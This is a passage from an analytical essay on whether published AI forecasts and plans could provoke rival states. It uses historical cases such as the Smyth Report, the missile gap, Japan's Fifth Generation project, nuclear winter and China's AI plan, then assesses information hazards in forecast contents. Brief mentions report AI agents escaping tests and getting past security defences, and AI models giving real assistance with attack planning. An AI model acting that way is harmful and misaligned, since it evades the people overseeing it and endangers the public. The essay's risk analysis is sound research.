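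In the meantime the United States had published a book on how it had made the bomb. The army released about 1,000 copies of a report by the physicist Henry Smyth a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and Princeton University Press published it in September. Anyone could later buy a copy from the government for 35 cents, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that scientists wanted Americans to have the facts they needed as citizens, while the military wanted to limit what anyone could say. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, let Smyth describe which methods of producing bomb material had worked and roughly how, because he thought a rival could easily learn this from newspapers. He withheld technical details. Critics at the time replied that the general picture was the more important secret, because anyone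 who followed it would discover the details along the way.

A memorandum from the period, now in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents, reports the same disagreement between Groves, who insisted that the Smyth report revealed nothing important, and scientists close to the project. It also sensibly points out that the essential secret was lost on 6 August, because the only reliable way to keep a device secret is to hide its existence. After Hiroshima had proved that a bomb could work, the Smyth report showed which ways of making one were worth trying.

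Soviet scientists read the report closely. The first edition said that an unforeseen effect called poisoning, in which the products of fission absorb neutrons, had nearly stopped the large American reactors. The Princeton edition omitted this sentence, but the Russian translation, which otherwise followed that edition, included it. Wellerstein takes this as an example of censorship drawing attention to what it was meant to hide. He may be right, but one of his readers found the same sentence in the British edition of 1945, so the translators could have seen it there without noticing the omission.

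The translation circulated widely, and in 1946 a copy reached the labour camp where Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn was a prisoner. By his own account, he read it over two nights and later lectured on it to a seminar in a Moscow prison cell. A geneticist in the audience, who had known nothing about the bomb, filled in some of what Solzhenitsyn had forgotten. The report also reached China. LinguaHiroshima, a catalogue of writing about the bombings, lists a translation by a military ordnance school in Chongqing.

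How much time the Smyth Report saved the Soviet project is uncertain. The project's leaders already had a fairly detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, and they copied that design for their first test. But Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where this information came from, and they credited him with remarkable intuition. He could give the report to anyone, which was probably its main advantage over stolen documents in a programme with tens of thousands of technical staff.

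Holloway did not estimate how much time the Smyth Report saved, but he did give an estimate for a hundred tons of uranium oxide that Soviet scientists found in Germany. Khariton told him that, according to Kurchatov, the oxide had saved a year on the first reactor. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium, and later it had to shut down its first plutonium reactor for a year. Kurchatov had promised a bomb by 1947, but the test took place in August 1949. If uranium supply and faulty reactors determined how fast the project moved, a book about the general approach can't have saved much time.

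### An announcement and a secret test

The clearest case of an American announcement changing Soviet policy came a few months after that test. In summer 1949, Soviet physicists had told Beria that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible and recommended going ahead. Beria did nothing, at first because he was preoccupied with the atomic bomb. In early February 1950, the *New York Times* carried President Truman's announcement that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them later that month. In his covering letter, Beria wrote that the weapon would be difficult and expensive to build but that the Soviet Union needed it because the Americans would have it.

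This kind of evidence is missing for Beijing and the AI forecasts. The policy changed within weeks, the previous recommendation had gone unused, and the official in charge wrote down his reason. The announcement contained little about how to build the weapon, which two groups of Soviet physicists had been studying since 1948, but it showed Beria that his rival had decided to pursue it.

In November 1952 the United States tested a device with a yield of ten megatons, hundreds of times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and this time Moscow learned much less. Holloway said Soviet officials didn't know the yield and weren't even sure the device was thermonuclear, so they paid it only limited attention. American tests in the Pacific in 1954 seem to have prompted the Soviet breakthrough in design, after Soviet aircraft collected the radioactive debris. On this account, silence about the 1952 test kept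 Moscow from feeling pressure to match it for well over a year.

### The missile gap

Secrecy can also leave people afraid of a threat that doesn't exist. In a forecast to the Senate in August 1958, Senator John F. Kennedy said that the United States was "rapidly approaching" a dangerous period in which its missiles would lag behind the Soviet Union's (*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*). Roswell Gilpatric, who became deputy secretary of defence under Kennedy, later explained that the missile gap had rested on estimates of Soviet goals and plans, not on actual Soviet forces (Digital Commonwealth, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*).

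President Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the missile gap, because American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union and found little sign of a large missile force. The photographs did not cover the whole country, so even officials who had seen them could not be certain. Eisenhower could not easily publish them, because they would have shown Moscow how much the Americans could see and, until a U-2 was shot down in May 1960, would have meant admitting to illegal flights. According to Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*, his administration instead argued that its bombers and the missiles soon to join them could "destroy everything", so the country did not need more destructive power. In October 1960 Kennedy was still telling voters that American strength relative to the Soviet Union "has been slipping" (*Excerpts of Speech by Senator John F. Kennedy, American Legion Convention*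 (1960)). *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, an article in a Marine Corps history journal, says that the myth increased tension while it lasted and contributed to the deployment of American missiles in Europe.

Gilpatric told WGBH that Kennedy's officials had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. When Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told reporters this, he embarrassed the White House. A memo from the same period, published by the Office of the Historian, recommended that the government avoid any suggestion of weakness "no matter what substantive facts the review may reveal". A rival has little reason to believe a government's claim of superiority if the government would make it regardless of the facts.

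Gilpatric's speech of 21 October 1961, to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, was harder to dismiss. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts. He said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons, and that the American forces left after a surprise attack would be at least as powerful as everything the Soviet Union could launch in a first strike. The comparison implied that Washington knew roughly how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, already knew the number was small, but he learned from the speech that the Americans knew it too.

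In another interview, for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), Gilpatric said that the speech was meant to convince Moscow that the administration would stand firm over Berlin, and to persuade American allies to strengthen their conventional forces. Kennedy read the text in advance, and the secretary of state changed parts of it. The American build-up continued. Gilpatric said in the speech that the government was speeding up deliveries of missile submarines and expanding production of the Minuteman missile. The air force had at first wanted several thousand Minutemen, and McNamara eventually recommended 1,000.

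### Did the speech help to put missiles in Cuba?

Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba in May 1962, seven months after the speech. Those who connect the two argue that Gilpatric had exposed Khrushchev's talk of Soviet missile strength as a bluff, so Khrushchev needed a quick way to make the threat real.

The CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) supports part of this. It judges that the plan appealed to Khrushchev mainly because of its effect on the balance of power. Forty launchers in Cuba would have increased the number of Soviet strategic missiles able to hit the United States by more than 60%, and much sooner than building long-range missiles at home would have. The study also says that American officials' continued expressions of confidence in spring 1962 confirmed his judgement that he needed the bases. But it warns that almost every question about Soviet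 motives had two or more possible answers.

*"Documentary Evidence" and Llewellyn Thompson's Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives* (Zelikow, 2018) has better evidence on timing, though it concerns a different disclosure. On 12 May 1962 Khrushchev was furious about an article by the journalist Stewart Alsop, which the Kennedy administration had used to advertise American nuclear superiority and its willingness to escalate over Berlin. Khrushchev said the idea of a missile base in Cuba came to him the following week. Zelikow thinks Khrushchev's main aim was to win in Berlin by making the Americans feel vulnerable too. That September Khrushchev told a visiting member of Kennedy's cabinet that it had been a long time since the United States could "spank us like a little boy".

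Others put more weight on Cuba itself. The notes from the Soviet leadership's meeting on 21 May cover the missiles under the heading of helping Cuba, and Colhoun argues in *The Untold Origins of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that American operations against Fidel Castro's government were a major factor in the decision. Zelikow considers the defence of Cuba mostly a cover story, though he accepts that there are reasonable arguments for mixed motives.

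Khrushchev would have had few missiles whether or not Gilpatric mentioned it, which weakens the case against the speech. The CIA's arithmetic would have been just as attractive to him without the speech. But American officials took away his ability to bluff, and they did it repeatedly and in a tone that he found arrogant. This probably made the Cuban plan more appealing, though no document shows that he would have rejected it otherwise. Silence also had risks, since Khrushchev might have pushed harder over Berlin if he had believed that his bluff was still working.

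Resentment does seem to have influenced later Soviet policy. Holloway said that after the crisis, the Soviet leaders decided to match the number of American weapons, mainly because they thought the United States would not otherwise treat them as equals.

### How a scenario forecast differs

Joliot and Fermi had measurements that few laboratories could make, and Smyth described factories that already existed. *AI 2027* contains nothing comparable. It is more like the newspaper stories of 1939, which discussed atomic bombs without leading any government to build one. Governments paid attention when their own physicists wrote to them. A forecast may have a more receptive audience today, because officials can try current AI systems themselves, whereas no working reactor existed in 1939.

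Truman and Gilpatric also had authority that forecasters lack. Truman could order the development of a hydrogen bomb, and Gilpatric spoke for a president with thousands of nuclear weapons.

Kennedy's 1958 speech is a closer parallel. He was outside the administration and used estimates of Soviet plans to predict what the Soviet Union would build, and the officials who had better information could not publish it. An American forecaster who predicts a secret Chinese race to superintelligence could make the same kind of mistake, and officials who knew better could again be unable to correct it publicly. Americans would probably be the first to act on such a mistake, as they were with the missile gap.

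An author who decides not to publish a forecast is unlikely to reveal anything by staying silent. Flerov could draw a conclusion from the missing papers because physicists had been publishing steadily and then suddenly stopped. Nobody in Beijing will notice the absence of a scenario they never expected. If the AI Futures Project suddenly stopped publishing, people would notice, but they would probably suspect a lack of money before a secret government programme. Research from AI companies is more like the physics of 1940. If several companies stopped publishing on the same technique in the same month, a Chinese engineer would have good reason to investigate.

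## Have public forecasts and plans moved rival states before?

Governments have also reacted to texts that, like scenario forecasts, described the future. In 1981 Japan announced a plan for a new kind of computer, and the United States and Europe soon had their own programmes. In 1983 American scientists predicted that a nuclear war would darken and freeze much of the world. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI, nine months after the White House had published reports on AI.

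### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry told a conference in Tokyo that Japan would spend ten years building computers that could reason, hold a conversation and draw on large stores of knowledge. The ministry called them the fifth generation, after four earlier generations of hardware, from vacuum tubes to very dense chips. Work began in 1982. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) described the goal as a machine with 1,000 processing units that could draw inferences in parallel from a billion items of information, and could listen and speak.

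Foreign governments had some reason to believe this. An earlier research project led by the same ministry had helped Japanese companies win most of the world market for the newest memory chips. According to *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, a favourable account in the project's own archive, the visiting government delegations concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products.

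The responses came quickly. A group of American companies founded a research consortium, MCC, in 1982. Britain started the Alvey programme, and the European Community started ESPRIT. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced its Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983. The Soviet Union also tried to build next-generation computers. *Project START*, an article about that effort, lists MCC, ESPRIT and Alvey as responses to "Japan's challenge".

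| Programme | Years | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | $400 million to $850 million |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–1988 | £350 million, including £200 million from the government |
| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion European currency units, half of it from companies |

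Pan gives the higher figure for Japan. The more common estimate is a little over 50 billion yen, or about $400 million. At the exchange rates of the time, the three foreign programmes in the table cost roughly $2.7 billion, which is three to seven times as much as the Japanese project that had alarmed their governments, depending on which estimate is used for Japan.

Each government also had reasons of its own. British AI research had been short of money since 1973, when a report by the mathematician James Lighthill called work on robots a spectacular disappointment and, as Pan recounts, recommended cancelling it. The Alvey programme brought AI back under a new name, "intelligent knowledge-based systems". In Brussels, the industry commissioner Étienne Davignon was already urging Europe's largest electronics companies to work together. DARPA had funded AI since the 1960s. It wanted a self-driving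 vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles, none of which Japan had proposed to build.

The Japanese announcement probably made these programmes larger and earlier than they would otherwise have been. People who already wanted money for computing could now point to a rival and a deadline.

In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan meant to dominate the computer industry through AI, and they urged the United States to set up a national centre for the technology. Feigenbaum had also co-founded companies that sold AI software. Of the texts from this episode, the book most resembles *Situational Awareness*, because private citizens wrote it and used a rival's ambitions to argue for action at home. But it came too late to cause most of the responses. MCC already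 existed, Alvey's committee had reported in 1982, and ESPRIT was well into its planning. The book may have helped DARPA's programme in Congress, though by then anyone in Washington who followed computing had heard about the Japanese plan.

The forecast was wrong. The Japanese researchers did build parallel computers that ran logic programs quickly, but ordinary commercial machines improved so fast that few people wanted special ones. By 1992, Pan writes, the project had made no breakthroughs on the key technical problems. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an online history, a two-year follow-on project moved the software to ordinary computers, and the institute that ran the work closed in March 1995. The foreign programmes didn't produce thinking machines either. Their most lasting result was in Europe, where companies and universities from different countries had almost no contact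 before ESPRIT. Afterwards, governments organised their funding as standard around joint research at an early stage, before companies start competing over products.

A forecast can therefore prompt rivals to act even if it is inaccurate. The governments that responded to Japan's project could not have known in 1982 that it would disappoint, and waiting to find out would have seemed reckless. They lost money and suffered some embarrassment by misjudging AI, but a government that made the same mistake about superintelligence could lose much more.

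### Nuclear winter

The warning about nuclear winter is the best-known modern case of scientists alerting rival powers to a shared danger. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a paper in *Science* that drew partly on studies of dust storms on Mars. They argued that cities burning in a nuclear war would fill the upper air with smoke, which would absorb sunlight and warm the air around it while the ground below went dark and cold.

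*The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret CIA assessment, since declassified, summarises the paper's estimates. In the main scenario, 10,400 weapons with a total yield of 5,000 megatons put 225 million tons of smoke into the atmosphere. Sunlight across the northern mid-latitudes falls by more than 95% for over a week, and land temperatures stay below freezing for about three months. Even 100 megatons could have large effects if the targets were cities.

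If this was right, a country could destroy every enemy missile in a surprise attack and still ruin its own harvests. As in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, winning would not protect the winner. Sagan suggested that the threshold might lie between 500 and 2,000 warheads, and the two superpowers then had tens of thousands.

Soviet scientists joined the research before the paper was published. The American team presented its findings to other scientists in Boston in April 1983, and the CIA thought the Soviet side probably got its basic data there. By August, Vladimir Aleksandrov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had prepared a report in English for a conference in Sicily. He used a climate model he had adapted from an American one during research visits to the United States. In November, scientists in Washington and Moscow discussed the findings over a satellite link.

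Western newspapers described the Soviet work as independent confirmation. The CIA had good reasons to disagree. The research was "derived almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models", and Aleksandrov's team had assumed about 700 million tons of smoke, more than twice the highest American estimate. Their model predicted that temperatures over the United States would fall by about 40°C, against around 10°C in comparable Western models. Soviet scientists admitted the uncertainties in private but told the public that the effects were certain and severe.

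The agency concluded that Moscow was interested in nuclear winter mainly as propaganda. Soviet delegates used it at international conferences to argue that the American arsenal was too large, and Aleksandrov testified before Congress. Soviet media did not tell domestic audiences that their government opposed deep cuts. If an author warns both sides of a danger, one government may therefore repeat the warning to the other's citizens without changing its own policy.

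The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's recent *The Kremlin's pipe dream* attributes the theory to the KGB and describes a Russian plan to revive it, ideally with the help of American science communicators. Russia may well have such a plan, but the CIA's account from the time is better evidence about the theory's origin. According to that account, the idea spread from American scientists to Soviet ones.

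The warning reached senior Soviet leaders. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who organised the Soviet research, said he had personally briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. It is less clear whether the leaders believed him, and the CIA admitted that it did not know their private views.

The agency was more confident about what Soviet officials would do. It expected no change in Soviet nuclear policy "solely as a result" of the research, because the science was not yet convincing and Soviet officials saw no sign that the United States was changing its own forces. Soviet strategy relied on massive strikes, so they would probably demand exceptionally strong proof before accepting a theory that implied such strikes were suicidal. The assessment also proposed a sensible test of Soviet belief in nuclear winter. If the government started storing enough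 food to survive a year without a harvest, it was probably taking the theory seriously.

These were predictions, made in December 1984. President Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in February 1985, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power the next month. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev recalled that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. In a Retro Report documentary, the physicist Frank von Hippel cites Gorbachev's testimony that nuclear winter increased Gorbachev's concern about the arms race. The film then shows Reagan and Gorbachev signing the December 1987 treaty that abolished a class of missiles.

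No known document shows that Gorbachev cut any missiles because of the nuclear winter theory. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986, and the treaty still left each side with many times more warheads than Sagan's threshold. A leader who had based his policy on nuclear winter would have had little reason to stop at that level. Gorbachev had other reasons to want arms control, including a weak economy and, from April 1986, the Chernobyl disaster. Most historians give nuclear winter a small role, though some argue that it had a real effect on debate in both countries. Gorbachev's own recollection deserves some weight, but he gave it many years later, when he was explaining his greatest achievement. The theory probably strengthened his belief that nobody could win a nuclear war.

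### AlphaGo, the White House and China's AI plan

On 12 October 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, and a third followed on 20 December. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2016), in *What to Learn from US Govt Strategy on AI*, noted that the presidential election drew attention away from the first two. The White House put one of these reports, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in the public domain for worldwide use and asked translators only to add a disclaimer and send in a copy. A website at Beijing Normal University hosts a Chinese translation.

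On 20 July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a Foreign Policy opinion piece by the American analysts Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania, lists recommendations that the plan shares with earlier White House reports: more long-term research funding, closer work between companies and the state, training for AI specialists, and preparation for the technology's risks. Allen and Kania wrote that a reader could be forgiven for thinking that the Chinese drafters had the White House reports "on their desks".

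That list is weak evidence of copying, since almost any government planning for AI would include those four items. Allen and Kania also found similarities in specific details, which are stronger evidence. But much of the later support for the claim comes from Kania, who had helped to translate the plan. In February 2018 Kania said in Business Standard's *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent* that the American reports were "seemingly the impetus" for it. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania wrote more cautiously that early American steps towards a strategy "appear to have heightened" Beijing's fear of falling behind. For this, the essay cites only one of the American reports and no Chinese source. No drafter of the plan has publicly confirmed the link.

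There is better evidence that the drafters knew about the reports. After meeting senior Chinese officials on four trips in 2018, Allen wrote in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, that Chinese government bodies "routinely translate, disseminate, and analyze" American reports on AI. The plan's opening says that the major developed countries were hurrying to issue AI plans and policies, and gives this as a reason for China to plan at the national level. The passage names no country, but in early 2017 the United States was the most obvious example.

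The plan's technical core, however, came from China. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, by the engineer Pan Yunhe, had proposed five directions for research: learning from big data, crowd intelligence on the internet, combining text with images and sound, systems that join people with machines, and autonomous machines. The State Council's plan names the same five as the new focus of AI development. In November 2017, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, Pan became head of the committee advising on the plan. His article discusses AlphaGo and Japan's failure, which taught him that software and innovation should lead and hardware should follow. It never mentions the White House reports, though Pan was still checking the article's references in November 2016, a month after the first two reports came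 out.

China had also started planning before the reports appeared. It issued a three-year action plan for AI in May 2016. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020) describes a paper by Chinese researchers, many of whom had worked on the 2017 plan. The paper gives the plan's dates as 2015 to 2030, which may mean that preparation began in 2015, or only that the researchers counted from a convenient year.

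The Chinese government also had domestic motives. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, argued that the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and saw AI as a way to stay relevant. Creemers compared the plan to a wish list for Santa. Singer and Sheehan linked the plan to an existing economic strategy of seeking new sources of growth, and to China's success with state support for 5G. The state also had a means of financing in place, having created an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year from 2013 to 2018.

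People who advised the Chinese government named one foreign influence on the plan, the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* relays a New York Times report in which two unnamed professors said that AlphaGo's victories had played a role. Popular accounts mostly credit its victory over the Chinese champion Ke Jie, but that match ended on 27 May 2017 and the plan is dated 8 July. Six weeks is very little time to write a national strategy and get every ministry to agree to it. AlphaGo's defeat of the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 came early enough to influence the plan, and Pan cites it.

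The White House reports probably helped Chinese officials who wanted a national plan to make their case, and may have brought the plan forward by some months. China would most likely have published a similar plan without the reports.

### How Americans read the Chinese plan

The plan soon had readers in Washington. Kania, Creemers and other translators published DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) on 1 August, 12 days after the original. In the accompanying analysis, Creemers warned against treating the plan as "a Chinese ploy for world domination", because much of it dealt with problems such as healthcare for an ageing population and traffic in big cities.

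Many Americans remembered China's plan mainly for its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race began with this plan. The article also describes a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and a think tank compared the contest with the space race. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress, introduces the subject with the Chinese plan, followed by the American defence strategy of January 2018, which named AI as a key technology.

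In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had been quoting the Chinese plan's targets in public since 2017 and would later co-write *Superintelligence Strategy*. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in AI. It proposed spending $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research by 2026 and tightening controls on chipmaking equipment.

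China's plan was one of several causes of the American response. Chinese companies were already strong, and New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* points out that they had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Washington was also quarrelling with Beijing over trade and industrial policy. Still, it is easier to defend the claim that the Chinese plan influenced American policy than the reverse, because the American documents cite the plan by name and date. Congress would probably have done something about AI without the plan, but its members would not have had such a quotable statement of what China wanted.

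It is hard to say who started this exchange, because each side could honestly describe its own plan as a response to the other. In the military version, which Kania describes in the Hoover Institution essay, American defence leaders adopted a strategy built on robots and learning machines because they saw China and Russia catching up. Chinese officers studied the strategy closely, and it intensified their own push for military AI.

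### Ambition and danger

The Japanese and Chinese plans led to new programmes or institutions in rival states within about two and a half years. The nuclear winter forecasts led to conferences, joint research and speeches, but to no known change in Soviet forces in the first two years. Any later influence on Gorbachev is disputed.

Part of the reason is that a government can respond to a rival's ambition on its own, and some domestic groups will benefit from the response. British computer scientists, European electronics companies and DARPA all received funding because of Japan's announcement. A serious Soviet response to nuclear winter, however, would have taken missiles away from the armed forces, which gave them strong reason to find fault with the science.

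The two messages also need different amounts of proof. A government could respond to Japan's effort simply because it might succeed, and overreacting would only waste money. To act on nuclear winter, a government had to trust a climate model whose most important input, the amount of smoke, was uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

Waiting for the other side to act probably mattered too, though logically it should have mattered less than in an AI race. If a country's own first strike would starve its people, it has a reason to give up that option whatever its rival does. The CIA nevertheless thought Soviet leaders would look for a response from Washington before making their own.

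The comparison is seriously flawed because the announcements of ambition came from governments with budgets, while the warning came from five scientists with no authority or money to commit. Rivals may respond to governments rather than to ambition itself. Like the scientists, *AI 2027* has no authority, but it conveys both ambition and a warning, so these cases don't settle which message a foreign official would act on.

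Warnings can also succeed. In 1974 two chemists argued that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 both the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to limit them. By then British scientists had measured a hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and chemical companies expected to be able to sell substitutes. Governments had no comparable measurement of nuclear winter and no cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. They can now observe AI agents escaping from tests, but nobody has a substitute for advanced AI that would be as easy to accept as a new refrigerant.

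### The cases people remember

A list of famous examples makes published forecasts and plans look more influential than they are. Suppose 10 of 200 prominent forecasts and plans move a rival state. People will remember most of the 10, say 9, because something happened afterwards, but perhaps only 6 of the other 190. Anyone who collects the well-known cases will then find that 9 out of 15, or 60%, moved a rival, although the true share is 5%.

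In 1992, as Japan's Fifth Generation project ended, the same ministry launched another ten-year computing programme, Real World Computing, on a similar scale. It caused no comparable alarm abroad, and few people outside the field have heard of it. By then foreign governments had watched one Japanese forecast fail, and Japan's economic boom was over. Together, the two projects suggest that whether announcing a national computing programme provokes rivals depends heavily on what they already fear. Studying only the first would make such announcements seem provocative in general.

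Less than two months after China released its AI plan in the summer of 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "rule the world", a remark the Congressional Research Service cited to Congress. People have quoted it ever since, but the United States did not build its AI policy around Russia, which had no AI industry to match China's. Canada and Japan both published national AI strategies in March 2017, and neither led to an American commission.

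People with something to gain also help decide which stories survive. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted a national AI centre. Allen and Kania's account of China borrowing an American plan appeared when the Trump administration had done little with that plan, and it made a good argument for funding the plan. An account in which the foreign text had no effect would have been less useful to them and less likely to be published, though this doesn't make their accounts false.

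Selection can also hide influence. If Soviet officers had changed their targets after reading about nuclear winter, the only records would have been secret, and the CIA thought it likely that some classified Soviet analysis of the subject existed. But texts that influence no one are much more common, so the remembered cases probably still exaggerate the effect overall. A fairer test would start from a complete list, such as every national AI strategy published between 2017 and 2019, and count how many led a rival government to spend new money within two years.

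## Which parts of a strategic forecast are hazardous to publish?

A long scenario contains dates, estimates, warnings and a plot, and a hostile reader can use some of these more easily than others. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm, and four of its categories apply to strategic forecasts.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled reader can develop without further help. The news from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked was an idea hazard. The Smyth Report came closer to a data hazard.

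Repeating an idea can create an attention hazard even if someone else published it first. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for an effective one, and public discussion of the worst dangers shortens that search. The better defenders are at identifying their own greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender. Bostrom's example is the serious academic who avoids a subject popular with crackpots for fear of being taken for one. The stakes are higher between governments, as when President Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement prompted Beria to seek a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

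The American AI forecasts contain little hazardous data, so any harm they do probably comes from ideas, attention and signals.

### The anthrax memo

Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons is an unusually well-documented example of an attention hazard. After the American intervention in Afghanistan in 2001, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said came from the office of Muhammad Atif, who had run al-Qaeda's military committee. The files included a message about biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had sent to Atif on 15 April 1999. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes Zawahiri as writing that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that the enemy had done this by repeatedly worrying in public about how easy the weapons were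 to make.

He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to alert Americans to the danger of anthrax. Cohen said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. In May 1999 Zawahiri and Atif started a chemical and biological weapons programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

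The programme never produced a usable weapon. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, couldn't obtain a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. Long War Journal (2008) quotes the 9/11 Commission's finding that Sufaat spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport. The American intervention ended this work, and Malaysian police arrested him in December 2001. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had got further than intelligence agencies first thought.

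The memo is good evidence because Zawahiri named the cause in private, to a colleague he had no obvious reason to mislead. It doesn't show that al-Qaeda would have ignored such weapons without the American warnings. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* cites earlier evidence, a defector's testimony that he had helped al-Qaeda look for uranium in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994. The group already wanted a weapon of mass destruction, and American warnings probably steered it towards biological weapons and gave it the mistaken impression that they would be easy to make.

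The added risk from drawing attention to a danger is roughly the product of three probabilities: that the reader hadn't already taken the idea seriously, that the text persuades the reader to try it, and that the attempt succeeds. Suppose these are 80%, 50% and 1% for a terrorist group, which gives an added risk of 0.4%. For a major power they might be 5%, 20% and 50%, which gives 0.5%. The results are similar even though the major power is much more likely to succeed, mainly because it has probably thought of the idea already.

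Advanced AI could raise a terrorist group's chance of success. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), notes that Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars and still killed only 13 people in its subway attack. He fears that AI and synthetic biology will lower the barriers, and he cites a test of 27 AI models in which a third gave "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning an attack. If a group's chance of success rose from 1% to 10%, the risk added by a warning that caught its attention would rise from 0.4% to 4%, even if the wording stayed the same.

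### A forecast's contents

Five kinds of content in a strategic forecast might interest a hostile reader.

| Content | Does a capable state already know it? | Do smaller actors? | What the text adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Roughly | Often not | Mostly emphasis |
| Who leads | Yes, for its own side | Partly, but few can use it | A little detail |
| Weak security | Yes, or it can test | Partly | Emphasis, unless the author names a flaw |
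| Options for sabotage | Yes | In outline | Emphasis, and a signal of intent |
| Ideas for seizing power | The state probably does, but individuals inside it may not | Often not | Sometimes the idea itself |

Any competent ministry can work out its own timeline, and the AI Futures Project has put its forecasting model online, where readers can change the assumptions and see how the dates move. The most revealing information behind the group's latest forecast came from another research group, METR. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Beijing would have struggled to work that out from released models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then calculated what METR's estimate meant for their dates. If anyone published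 hazardous data here, it was METR rather than the forecasters, but a verified slowdown would depend on measurements like METR's.

The forecasters can tell Beijing little about who leads in AI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put Chinese models about seven months behind on a combined benchmark score. It still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power, but admitted that it didn't have "a great sense" of the true figure and that its staff "aren't China experts". None of this is useful to a terrorist group. It might help a small country decide which superpower's AI to rely on, but that country can look up the same benchmarks.

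Warnings about weak security deserve more care, mainly because criminals may learn more from them than China would, since China can test the companies' defences itself. *AI 2027* described its leading company as secure by mid-2026 against crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists and disgruntled employees. The AI Futures Project concluded in August that Anthropic and OpenAI weren't yet that secure, because current AI agents could still get past their defences, though it thought the protection of model weights might be better. A criminal could learn from this that an attempt might be worthwhile, but not how to make one. An author who described a particular flaw would be publishing hazardous data, which attackers could use until the company fixed the flaw.

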